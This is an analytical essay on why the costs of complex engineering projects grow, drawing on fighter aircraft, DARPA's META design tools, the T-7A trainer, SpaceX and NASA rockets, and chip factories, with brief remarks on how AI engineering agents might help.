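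One organisational cause, joint development for several services, does have fairly direct evidence. The Pentagon built the F-35 as a single programme for three services in the hope of saving money. *An Expensive Joint*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports RAND's finding that nine years after the programme began, its projected lifetime cost was higher than three separate fighters would have cost. RAND also found no evidence that earlier joint programmes had saved money.

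Airliners are a useful comparison because they are also complex but have commercial buyers. Johnstone collected prices for 46 passenger jets introduced up to 2019. Price per pound rose 2.4% a year in real terms for short-range aircraft and 2.0% for long-range ones, about half the rate for fighters. These are list prices, which can differ a lot from costs because manufacturers often sell the first aircraft at a loss. The comparison is also uneven because airlines don't need stealth. Even so, the comparison suggests that military demands account for much of the cost escalation in fighters, and that aircraft with many linked parts can improve without prices rising as fast.

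### Attempts to leave the trend

Since customers drove so much of the cost growth, they might be able to stop it by asking for less. The Air Force tried this with the F-16 by setting a target cost and designing the aircraft to meet it. Gansler judged the result a considerable success at first, but later modifications pushed the price back towards the trend.

The Air Force then tried again to limit costs with its next fighter, which became the F-22. The historical trend implied a cost of around $100 million per aircraft, but the Air Force set a target of $35 million to $40 million, or roughly $70 million to $80 million in 2018 dollars. For a fifth-generation fighter with the F-22's empty weight of about 43,000 pounds, Johnstone's regression gives a cost of about $175 million, more than twice the inflation-adjusted target.

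Its successor, the F-47, appears to continue the rise in unit costs. *The $300 Million Math Problem Behind America's F-47 6th-Gen Fighter Fleet* (2026) gives a price of $300 million each for a fleet of 185 to 200. That figure matches the estimate Frank Kendall made as Secretary of the Air Force before Boeing won the contract, so it is weak evidence of what the aircraft will actually cost. The first flight is due in 2028 (Stassis, 2026, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*).

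If prices kept rising 4% a year from Johnstone's 2019 figure, a new fighter would cost about $225 million in 2030. A $300 million F-47 would be well above even that slower trend. Johnstone expected the next generation to cost more than $200 million, unless digital design tools like those Boeing used on the T-7A trainer changed the pattern.

Competition is unlikely to hold prices down either. By 2008 mergers had left only two American fighter makers, according to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*. RAND thought that foreign competition would help, but that neither Congress nor the Pentagon would accept it. Boeing is now responsible for both of the next American fighters, the F-47 and the F/A-XX. In September 2026 the Navy chose it to build the F/A-XX (Losey 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*).

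Uncrewed aircraft are a more serious attempt to lower unit costs. The Air Force wants to buy large numbers of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly autonomously alongside crewed fighters. Kendall estimated their cost at $25 million to $30 million each, about a tenth of the price of an F-47. The two aircraft do different jobs, so the ratio does not show that air power has become ten times cheaper. But an air force that can accept losing some of its aircraft has less reason to pay for the last few percent of performance in each one.

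CSIS notes that a direct ancestor of the current programme began with a goal of $3 million per aircraft, so the expected price has already risen about tenfold in eight years. Buyers may have asked for a more capable aircraft, or the first goal may never have been realistic.

Removing the pilot can lower the price once without changing how fast it rises afterwards. If the second and third generations of uncrewed aircraft improve but still cost about $30 million each, they will have avoided the fighter cost trend. If each generation instead costs 50% more than the last, they will be following the same trend from a lower starting price.

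## Design software for military vehicles: DARPA's programme and the T-7A trainer

Johnstone thought digital design tools might change the pattern of fighter costs. These tools let engineers find bad interactions between parts on a computer before building them, so extra links between parts should add less development time. AI-driven design would be a more powerful version of this. The nearest historical evidence comes from Boeing's T-7A trainer and from a DARPA programme of the early 2010s that tried to develop military vehicles five times faster.

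Weapons take so long to develop that there is plenty of time to save. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's costliest weapons take just over 12 years on average to go from programme start to a first usable capability. The 43 programmes that have reached that point took 11 years on average, while 17 that have not expect to take more than 12. GAO thinks the average will rise further, because several programmes have no delivery date and others have kept their delivery dates but postponed the tests that must come first.

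Complexity is one likely cause of the worst cost overruns. In the RAND report *Extreme Cost Growth*, Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015) studied six Air Force programmes with extreme overruns. Five of them entered full development with immature technology and a design that was hard to integrate. But all six also managed risk badly, and many relied on optimistic cost estimates when more realistic ones were available. RAND chose these programmes for their cost growth, so we can't infer from them how many equally complex programmes stayed near their budgets.

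### DARPA's chart

DARPA called its programme Adaptive Vehicle Make. Its manager, Paul Eremenko, and his deputy made the case for it with a chart of how long complex products take to develop (Eremenko and Wiedenman, 2011, *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)*). The horizontal axis shows complexity, which they measured as the number of parts plus the number of lines of source code, on a logarithmic scale from a thousand to ten billion. The vertical axis shows the months spent on design, integration and testing.

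On the chart, aerospace vehicles take longer to develop as they become more complex, whereas chip designers used new methods to keep their development times roughly flat. Eremenko and Wiedenman also listed how fast costs had grown, without adjusting for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 4% a year over the same period, which allows a rough correction.

| Product | Period | Cost growth per year, unadjusted | Approximate growth after inflation |
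|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace systems | since 1960 | 8% to 12% | 4% to 8% |
| Cars | since 1960 | 4% | about zero |
| Integrated circuits | since 1970 | about zero | about −4% |

Cars became far more complex without becoming more expensive in real terms, and chips became cheaper. The corrected range for aerospace, by contrast, includes the 6.6% a year that Johnstone found for fighters.

The chart is weak evidence about complexity, however. Its complexity score adds the number of parts to the number of lines of code, which treats a bolt and a line of code as equally complex. Eremenko and Wiedenman estimated that an infantry fighting vehicle has at least 30,000 parts, not counting its software. If it also had a million lines of code, the parts would make up only 3% of its score. The score also leaves out the links between parts, and in McNerney and colleagues' model those links matter more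 than the number of parts.

The chart also has very few data points, marking aerospace vehicles and cars at only two past periods, the 1960s and the 1990s, plus a projected next generation. These industries differ in many ways besides complexity. Carmakers and chip companies sell products by the million, for instance, so they can recover a large investment in design tools much more easily than a company that builds a few hundred aircraft.

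The most serious problem with using the chart to estimate r is that, like Kurzweil's curves, it does not measure effort. A company can keep its schedule flat by hiring more engineers for each generation. Eremenko and Wiedenman labelled their goal a fivefold reduction in "development effort", but a shorter schedule does not necessarily mean less effort.

*The META Toolchain* (Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues, 2015), the developers' own account of the design software, says the fivefold goal came from comparing defence schedules with those of the chip and car industries. Meeting that goal would cut GAO's current average of 12 years to about two and a half.

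### How the META tools worked

DARPA's design software, META, was a response to a way of working that Eremenko and Wiedenman traced to a 1969 military standard. Engineers divide a vehicle by function into subsystems such as power, data and cooling, and separate teams optimise each one, mainly for size, weight and power consumption. When the teams put the subsystems together, one part overheats another or interferes with its electronics, and they have to redesign both.

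META tried to expose those interactions much earlier:

1. Engineers build a library of component models. Each model covers a component's size, mass, connections, performance and ways of failing, as well as the heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference it gives off.
2. A designer starts from one workable design and specifies alternatives for its parts. The software combines them and discards combinations that break simple rules.
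3. The software simulates how the remaining designs behave over time. It saves the slowest calculations, such as detailed analysis of heat and stress, for a few finalists.
4. Virtual test benches, which are requirements written as runnable programs, score every candidate.
5. Verification tools look for failures that simulations could miss. Some check all the possible behaviours of a design within the model, while others estimate the probability that it meets its requirements.

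A companion project, iFAB, would check whether a factory could make the design and then configure the factory to build it. The developers hoped the result would be "correct by construction", meaning that the vehicle would work when first built, without further redesign.

Making each design attempt cheaper by a fixed factor would not have changed r, but DARPA also wanted to reduce the extra effort that each further improvement takes. According to DARPA's *AVM*, one objective was verification that scales linearly with problem size. The number of possible links between parts grows much faster than the number of parts, so success would have removed much of the complexity penalty.

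The main estimate of META's benefits came from Olivier de Weck, the MIT engineer who helped devise the complexity formula described earlier. He simulated how a real project would have gone with META. The simulated project finished 4.4 times faster than the real one, according to *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post that summarises his paper. This shows that the fivefold goal was roughly consistent with how the tools were supposed to work, but not that they would work that way, because a simulation includes only the kinds of problem that its author thought of.

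### The FANG challenges

DARPA planned to test META in three public design contests called the FANG challenges. The first two, for a drivetrain and for a chassis with armour, each had a $1 million prize. The third offered $2 million for a complete infantry fighting vehicle, and DARPA wanted to design and build that vehicle within a year.

An earlier pilot project with a much simpler vehicle had gone well. Participants submitted 159 designs for a combat support vehicle in four weeks, and building the vehicle took another 14 weeks. Eremenko and Wiedenman described the pilot as an experiment in crowdsourcing that used existing commercial infrastructure, so it did not test META.

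More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams entered the drivetrain contest in 2013. In three months they submitted 51,424 candidate models for automatic scoring, or around 250 per team. That is good evidence that META made it easy to propose and score a design, though we can infer little from it about whether the scores were right.

A hull design challenge followed in 2014. The developers' 2015 account describes no contest for a complete vehicle, and the forum post infers that the programme ended without producing one. DARPA lists the programme as complete. The programme therefore never fully tested the central claim that a team could develop a whole fighting vehicle five times faster.

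Sztipanovits and colleagues were open about what remained unsolved:

- The component library was too limited for wider use. They warned that models nobody has validated make the analysis meaningless, however good the software that combines them.
- Simulating a whole vehicle from the most detailed component models took so much computing that it was becoming a bottleneck.
- Designers and manufacturers described products at very different levels of detail, which made it hard to plan the vehicle and its production together.
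- The tools focused on performance, with some attention to safety and reliability, but did not yet cover security or resilience.
- Showing a radical benefit would take carefully designed experiments and much more data.

META was itself a large integration project. The developers wrote about 1.5 million lines of code to connect roughly 29 open-source tools and eight commercial ones. Some of the work of making parts fit together had moved from the vehicle into the design software. This can still be worthwhile, since engineers can reuse the software on many vehicles, but only if they keep it and its library up to date.

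The developers started a company, Metamorph, to adapt the tools for electronics, and ran early pilots with firms including General Motors and Raytheon. The Army still lacks a new infantry fighting vehicle. Its current project, the XM30, was at the prototype stage in GAO's 2026 assessment, 15 years after Eremenko and Wiedenman presented their plan.

### The T-7A trainer

Unlike DARPA's fighting vehicle, the T-7A has been built and flown. Boeing developed it with the Swedish company Saab as a two-seat jet for training fighter pilots. In September 2018 the Air Force awarded Boeing a $9.2 billion contract for 351 aircraft and 46 simulators, to replace a trainer from the 1960s.

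Boeing presented the T-7A as proof that digital engineering worked. *Computer screen to first flight in three years*, a Boeing article (Jackson, 2020), reported that the aircraft went from design to first flight in 36 months. The company also said its methods had reduced assembly hours by 80% and halved software development time. Boeing expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2023, and the Air Force expected to have the T-7A in service in 2024.

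The first T-7As to fly were prototypes that differed substantially from the aircraft Boeing built afterwards, so the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) will not use their flight data in its final evaluation (DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*). Reaching first flight in three years was impressive, but much of the difficult work came later.

The emergency escape system has caused some of the longest delays. Engineers test such a system by ejecting dummies from a cockpit on a high-speed sled. The original version did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it performed especially badly with dummies representing the smallest pilots. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reported in 2023 that, after a test in late 2021, it took more than 15 months to carry out the next one successfully.

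Other problems also took years to resolve. In the 2025 fiscal year, Boeing was still working on the flight control software, noise and vibration, the aircraft's resistance to going out of control, and its handling at high angles of attack, when the nose points well above the direction of flight. DOT&E warned that the remaining tests could lead to further changes to the software and flight controls.

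| Milestone | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to start production | December 2023 | April 2026 |
| Entry into service | 2024 | 2027 (target) |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | fiscal year 2029 (planned) |

Better design software could not have prevented all of this. GAO attributes the latest testing delays to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and test aircraft that could not fly because of missing spare parts and problems with maintenance staff. Defense One reports that Boeing had bid too low for the contract. Boeing's losses on the programme had reached $1.8 billion by May 2026, according to SOFX's *Air Force Clears T-7A Production After 2-Year Delay* (2026).

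The Air Force approved initial production on 23 April 2026, with a $219 million contract for the first 14 aircraft and related support (Air Force Times, 2026, *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production*). GAO expects most development tests to finish by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029. The Air Force is deliberately building aircraft while it tests them, and has prepared to modify finished ones if it finds faults (McDonald, 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk full-rate production delays will not affect LRIP timeline*). GAO warns that such overlap often leads to overruns and delays.

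In September the Air Force reported the first flight that linked a T-7A to its ground simulators (Singsit, 2026, *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test*). By early November it had finished the escape system's last sled test, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots, although final qualification was still to come (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*). In mid-November the aircraft had not yet entered service, but would possibly do so in 2027 (Seck, 2026, *Too easy to fly?*).

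If the T-7A enters service in 2027, it will have taken about nine years from the main contract, compared with the six that Boeing and the Air Force expected. That is less than GAO's 12-year average, but a trainer is much simpler than most of the weapons in that average, so the difference does not show that digital design saved three years.

### A saving of about 20%

In May 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that he had tried to get reasonable data on how much digital engineering saves in cost and time, and that his best guess was about 20%. He called the method "over-hyped". His figure is a rough estimate, not a measurement, but he had access to many programmes and no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

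Kendall's explanation was that engineers can trust a computer model when a new design is a small step from an old one. When the design is very different, they have less reason to trust the model and need at least as much physical testing as before. He gave the T-7A as an example. It is a fairly conventional jet, but it still had enough new features to require years of tests.

He also saw a risk that engineers would use the time they saved to produce more versions of the design, since no engineer is ever completely happy with a design. That might improve the aircraft, but it would not arrive any sooner.

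Faster design can have such a modest effect because it doesn't shorten the other stages of a programme. Suppose design takes up 30% of a 12-year programme, and testing, integration and preparing for production take up the rest. Making design five times faster then shortens the programme to about 9.1 years, a saving of 24%. Even with instant design, the programme would take 8.4 years. The exact saving depends on the assumed 30%, but any tool that speeds up only one stage of development is limited by the time the other stages take. To meet DARPA's goal, META also had to eliminate most of the physical testing and redesign.

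A 20% saving would not offset escalation for long either. Applied to the price of fighters, it would cancel about three and a half years of increases at Johnstone's rate. A fivefold saving would cancel about 25 years. To slow the rise after that, the tools would have to keep improving or reduce the extra cost of each new generation.

Supporters of digital engineering have a reasonable reply. Will Roper, who had championed it as the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that the T-7A was the first aircraft of its kind and would have a lot of "first-mover learning things". He also conceded that digital engineering "isn't magic" (TWZ's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*). Officials and members of Congress had cited the B-21 bomber, which also relied on it, as largely on budget and on schedule. Kendall was more cautious, because the B-21 had not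 yet flown.

The T-7A was also only a partial test of what digital engineering could do. The Air Force describes it as its first aircraft designed and built with "all-digital methods" (AFLCMC's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*), but GAO found that the programme has no plans for a digital twin, a virtual copy of the aircraft that updates automatically with data from the real one. Only four of the 48 programmes GAO reviewed were developing or planning a twin that fully met its standards. Other programmes cited the expense, the shortage of skilled staff, and the difficulty of connecting data that companies own or that the government keeps on classified networks.

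RAND's advice from 2015 still seems sensible. Lorell and colleagues told planners to rely heavily on the costs of earlier programmes and to be sceptical of claims that a new approach will make the next programme much cheaper.

### What AI engineers could change

Eremenko later founded P-1 AI, which develops AI agents for engineering. The experience with META suggests that such agents could be most useful for building component models and connecting tools that were never made to work together. The developers had much more trouble with these tasks than with generating designs, and they called building the models time-consuming and error-prone. Today's AI systems are good at writing code, so they could probably do much of this work, and they could update the library whenever a component changed. An agent that only proposed more designs would add little, because the FANG teams already produced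 tens of thousands of candidates.

Physical tests would be harder to speed up. An AI system can write a model of an ejection seat in minutes, but engineers still need real ejections to find out whether the model is accurate for a small pilot at 550 knots. Good agents might reduce the number of tests by choosing the most informative ones or getting the design right sooner. The best evidence of this would be a vehicle that passed its physical tests in much less time than a similar one that human engineers designed with ordinary software.

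AI research has an advantage here because its product is software. An AI system can test a new training method by running it, without a sled or test aircraft. But large training runs are expensive, so developers try most ideas on small models first and then predict how they will work at full scale. Kendall's distinction probably applies to those predictions too. They should be fairly reliable for small changes to a familiar method and less so for a radically new one, which may need a full-scale run. Automating the design of experiments would not by itself shorten that run.

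## Rockets: a complex product whose cost fell

Rockets are at least as hard to build as fighters, yet sending a kilogram to orbit has become much cheaper, and nearly all of the drop came before AI could do engineering work. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, compiled data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Their figures include the cost of making the rockets but not of developing them.

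Launch costs dropped to roughly $20,000 per kilogram during the race to the Moon, then stayed about level until the early 1990s. A statistical test dates the latest acceleration in their decline to 2010, when SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew.

### Prices and costs per kilogram

Most comparisons of launch vehicles mix prices, which customers pay, with costs, which the builder or operator bears. The figures below all assume a full load. All except those for the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's current Moon rocket, are in 2018 dollars and come from Jones (2018), *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*.

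| Rocket | Destination | Dollars per kilogram | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | low Earth orbit | 5,200 | cost per launch |
| Space Shuttle | low Earth orbit | 61,700 | cost, from the programme's lifetime total |
| Falcon 9 | low Earth orbit | 2,700 | advertised price |
| Space Shuttle | space station | 105,800 | cost, from the programme's lifetime total |
| Falcon 9 with Dragon capsule | space station | 25,000 | contract price |
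| SLS Block 1B | the Moon | about 66,000 | projected production cost |

Falcon 9 is 23 times cheaper per kilogram than the Shuttle, but this overstates the difference because the Shuttle also carried a crew and a large workspace. For cargo to the space station, where Falcon 9 needs a capsule, the difference is only about fourfold. The Shuttle was also unusually expensive. Falcon 9's price per kilogram is only about half that of Saturn V, the 1960s rocket used for the Moon landings.

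The SLS figure is the rocket's production cost divided by its capacity to the Moon. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023) estimates that one Block 1B, an upgraded version, would cost at least $2.5 billion to produce, excluding systems engineering and integration. Payload, a space news site, gives its capacity to the Moon as 38 tonnes. Rockets can lift much more to low Earth orbit. If Block 1B could lift three times as much to that orbit, it would cost about $22,000 per kilogram, or eight times Falcon 9's price. NASA dropped the upgrade in February 2026. Zimmerman's *NASA IG* reports the inspector general's testimony that a launch of the existing version costs about $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems.

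Cheaper rockets have not necessarily meant cheaper launches for NASA. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes an analysis by Moon Kim of NASA. Kim found that what the agency pays for commercial launches has risen by nearly 3% a year above inflation since the mid-1990s, with no fall after 2016. Kim blames weak competition. NASA needs its launches whatever they cost, so providers can keep their savings.

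### What NASA's cost model predicted

The best evidence on why Falcon 9 was cheap to develop comes from NASA's own comparison. NASA used a cost model built on more than 130 past NASA and Air Force projects, according to New Space Economy's *How much would Falcon 9 have cost*.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two rounds of results, in millions of 2010 dollars.

| Estimate | Traditional NASA approach | Commercial approach |
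|---|---|---|
| First (one flight unit) | 3,977 | 1,695 |
| Revised (two test flight units) | 1,383 | 443 |

SpaceX spent far less on developing Falcon 9 than the first estimates. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* puts the development cost at just over $300 million. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) reports that NASA verified a total of about $390 million, including $90 million for Falcon 9's smaller predecessor, Falcon 1.

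The $4 billion estimate came mostly from bad inputs. After visiting SpaceX, NASA staff found that they had counted some structural weight as electronics and had underestimated how much hardware came from Falcon 1 or off the shelf. Correcting such errors helped cut the traditional estimate by 65%. Ansar and Flyvbjerg still use the first round of estimates to conclude that Falcon 9 was 4 to 10 times cheaper to develop than it would have been at NASA, but the revised estimate implies a factor of about 3.5.

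Both revised estimates are for the same rocket but assume different working arrangements between the customer and builder. The traditional estimate assumes a cost-plus contract, which reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, while the commercial estimate assumes a fixed price. NASA listed the commercial estimate's other assumptions in order of importance: no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, disciplined early engineering and fixed funding instead of annual budgets.

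But the fixed-price total also leaves out the builder's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems. Those items add $483 million to the traditional estimate and account for about half the gap. Without them, the traditional estimate is $900 million, against a fixed-price total of $443 million. In the model, organisation and contracts therefore account for roughly a twofold difference.

NASA already knew SpaceX's costs when it revised the inputs, so even the revised estimate is not an independent prediction. NASA also did no detailed analysis of why the costs were so low.

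### How SpaceX kept costs down

SpaceX makes most of its components itself. It told NASA that, by its own estimate, every dollar it sends to a subcontractor costs $3 to $5 because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. Its main American rival, United Launch Alliance, had hundreds of subcontractors at dozens of sites, a spread that Jones calls a political necessity for a government-funded jobs programme. Some of SpaceX's savings also came from its young engineers working a lot of unpaid overtime.

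Falcon 9's first stage has nine identical engines, and the larger Falcon Heavy is essentially three Falcon 9s. Other rockets use two or three kinds of engine to gain performance, at a higher cost. With one basic design, SpaceX had fewer parts to develop and got more practice at making each one.

Reusing a design does not by itself keep costs down, however. NASA based the SLS on the Shuttle's engines and boosters, and SpaceNews reports that the contracts for adapting them ran about $6 billion over budget and more than six years behind schedule. The old parts needed substantial changes to fit the new rocket.

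SpaceX also tested real hardware early and accepted that some of it would fail. Falcon 1 failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008 (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). SpaceX then upgraded Falcon 9 in 2013, 2015 and 2018 while continuing to fly it. A builder that cannot tolerate failure has to find faults through analysis and oversight instead, which Jones lists among the causes of high launch costs.

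Frequent flights spread fixed costs over more launches. The Shuttle needed about 11,000 people for launch operations, however rarely it flew, and it made 135 flights in 30 years. Falcon 9 flew more than 165 times in 2025. Experience with making the same rocket lowers its cost slowly. Terzi and Nicoli found that cost within a family of rockets falls by about 6% each time the family's cumulative payload doubles, so ten doublings would cut the cost by slightly less than half. Since 1995, most of the fall in average cost has come from customers moving to cheaper rockets.

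Reuse can't explain Falcon 9's original low price. SpaceX began landing and reusing the first stage later, and Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet reduced costs. However, SpaceX said that refurbishing its first reused booster cost less than half as much as building a new one.

Finally, SpaceX could set its own requirements and leave them alone. On NASA's SLS rocket, changing requirements raised costs. Dynetics, a contractor, was hired to supply an adapter connecting the rocket to its crew capsule. Changes that NASA ordered added $203 million to the contract, while Dynetics' own overruns added $62 million (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination*, 2026).

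Fixed-price projects can still go badly, and fixed prices seem to work best when the buyer knows what it wants and the builder knows how to make it. NASA moved a habitation module for its planned lunar space station to a fixed-price contract in 2021, before it had fully defined the station's requirements. It went back to cost-plus in 2024 as the contract's value rose from $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. The Space Review notes that Boeing's Starliner capsule also had serious problems under fixed funding.

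### A comparison of 203 missions

Ansar and Flyvbjerg tried to test SpaceX's approach more systematically. They distinguish bespoke projects, which start largely from scratch, from platforms, which reuse and gradually extend a common design. Their sample has 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021, but many of the missions have incomplete data.

| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
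|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% (122 missions) | 39.8% (15 missions) |
| Average time to completion | 82 months | 49 months |

SpaceX finished sooner, but it was not clearly better at predicting when it would finish. The difference in schedule overruns was not statistically significant, and every SpaceX project in the sample was late.

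The cost overruns for NASA and SpaceX are not really comparable. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's against the agency's estimate when it decided to go ahead, but for SpaceX they compared the company's winning bid with what the customer finally paid. Under a fixed-price contract, the company absorbs any overrun, so the customer's bill hardly changes. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this probably favours SpaceX, but argue that the gap between the two overruns is too large for the difference in baselines to explain.

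The study also compares different kinds of project. NASA often builds spacecraft unlike any before them, such as Mars Observer with its eight scientific instruments, whereas SpaceX mainly builds rockets and capsules that it can fly repeatedly. Because the study covers only two organisations, it can't separate the effect of platforms from the effects of the other differences between them.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg say SpaceX owes its existence to NASA's contracts. SpaceX also did not have to pay again for what governments had spent decades learning about how to build rockets. Its success is good evidence that a platform can make launches cheaper, but not that a private company could have developed rockets cheaply from scratch.

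### Starship

Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is a harder test of the same methods. It is 407 feet tall, with 33 engines on the booster and six on the upper stage, and SpaceX wants to reuse both stages. It should carry about 114 tonnes to low Earth orbit, five times as much as Falcon 9, according to Terzi and Nicoli's figures.

Starship's development has been much slower and more expensive than Falcon 9's. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). That is about 50 times Musk's figure for Falcon 9, without adjusting for inflation. Falcon 9 took four and a half years to reach its first launch. Starship's first orbital flight came after a decade of development, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026).

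Starship's first 13 test flights were all suborbital. The 14th reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, although one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). In November, the 15th flight released 26 more satellites, but a fault forced the booster to splash down instead of returning to its launch tower (EconoTimes, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026). SpaceX has therefore shown that Starship can deliver cargo, but has not yet shown that the whole rocket can be reused quickly and cheaply.

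Spending on Starship is now closer to NASA's spending on the SLS. NASA's inspector general projected that the SLS programme would cost $23.8 billion through 2025, and the rocket's first flight sent a capsule around the Moon. Starship's extra cost could still be worthwhile if full reuse works. Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram when Starship enters service, roughly a quarter of the 2025 average.

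That would be two doublings in the payload launched per dollar, but the implied return to research depends heavily on whose effort we count. If we count only SpaceX's initial spending on the Falcons and then its spending on Starship, the total has grown from about $0.4 billion to $15.4 billion. That is just over five doublings, so r would be about 0.4. Ansar and Flyvbjerg put the development of Saturn V at roughly $60 billion in today's money. If we include that in the starting total, Starship's $15 billion increases it by only a quarter, and r rises to about 6. Neither number is a usable estimate, and Starship has not yet delivered the saving.

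### Organisation or complexity?

NASA's revised model suggests that organisation and contracts can roughly double the cost of developing a rocket of given complexity. Changing requirements can add more, as the adapter contract shows. But at Johnstone's rate for fighters, costs double in about 11 years, so poor organisation could explain a longer rise only if it kept getting worse.

The average launch cost per kilogram stayed roughly level from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, when governments dominated the industry. Weak competition and cost-plus contracts can keep a product expensive for decades without making its price rise.

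Falcon 9 avoided part of the complexity penalty, rather than removing it, by using one basic engine, accepting modest performance and carrying no crew on its early flights. Starship gives up much of that simplicity, and its development has cost far more even though the same company is building it with many of the same methods. Some of the extra money pays for size and full reuse, so the increase does not reflect the complexity penalty alone. It still suggests that good organisation lowers the cost of a complex project, but that adding further complexity remains expensive.

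## Chip factories: what each generation costs and delivers

The cost of a leading chip factory has risen about twice as fast as the price of a fighter plane, yet for four decades each new generation of factories made computing cheaper. A chip factory, or fab, turns discs of silicon called wafers into chips. Machines coat a wafer with a thin film, print a circuit pattern on it with light and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat this for dozens of layers to build billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing.

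Generations have names such as 5nm and 3nm (nm stands for nanometres). The names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now only labels. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

### Where the money goes

Machines account for most of the cost of a fab. The figures below apply a breakdown from the business news site Quartz, based partly on an analysis by the newsletter Construction Physics, to a $20 billion fab.

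| Item | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All machines | 70% to 80% of the total | $14 billion to $16 billion |
| Lithography machines, which print the patterns | about 20% of the total | about $4 billion |
| Etching and coating machines | 40% to 50% of spending on machines | $5.6 billion to $8 billion |
| Building, including its services | 20% to 30% of the total | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| Air, exhaust and water systems | almost two-thirds of the building | $2.5 billion to $4 billion |

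Finer patterns require light of a shorter wavelength, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its previous model cost about $183 million, and its newest costs about $380 million. The consultancy Simon-Kucher expects that the next model, due in the early 2030s, may cost more than $700 million.

Newer chips also take more steps to make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, used EUV light on about 25 layers in its first 3nm process, almost double the number at 5nm, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). More steps require more machines, and more machines need a larger building, as BCG, another consultancy, points out.

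The building has to meet extreme tolerances. In the cleanest fabs, a cubic metre of air may contain no more than ten particles. The strictest vibration standard limits floor movement to 3.12 micrometres per second, so builders separate the foundations under sensitive machines from the rest of the structure. An average fab uses 10 million gallons of ultra-pure water a day. Small lapses are expensive. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that when a supplier's plant failed and sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab, TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

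### Rock's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore also described a second law, which he credited to Intel board member Arthur Rock. Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

We can test it against dated figures. Quartz puts the cost of a fab at about $4 million in the early 1970s (entered as 1972 in the table below) and at $14 billion in 2015. The figures for 2003 and 2005 come from trade reports reproduced in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*. The 2024 figure comes from TSMC's original plan for three fabs in Arizona, which *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts at $65 billion.

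| Year | Reported cost of one fab | Rock's law, starting from $4 million in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2005 | $3 billion (Intel's Fab 32) | $1.2 billion |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2024 | $21.7 billion (average of three) | $33 billion |
| 2026 | $10 billion to $20 billion or more | $46 billion |

Over the whole period to 2024, cost doubled about every 4.2 years, so the law holds well on average. But cost doubled every three and a half years up to 2005, and only about every seven years from then until 2024.

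TSMC's present plan for Arizona covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre for $165 billion, so each fab costs at most $27.5 billion on average. Quartz argues that the $165 billion matches what Rock's law would predict for today, but Rock's law is about the cost of a single fab.

None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose about 7.5-fold between 1972 and 2024, so the real cost of a fab grew by roughly 13% a year, compared with the 6.6% that Johnstone found for fighters. Some of that growth is due to size, since modern fabs process far more silicon than those of the 1970s.

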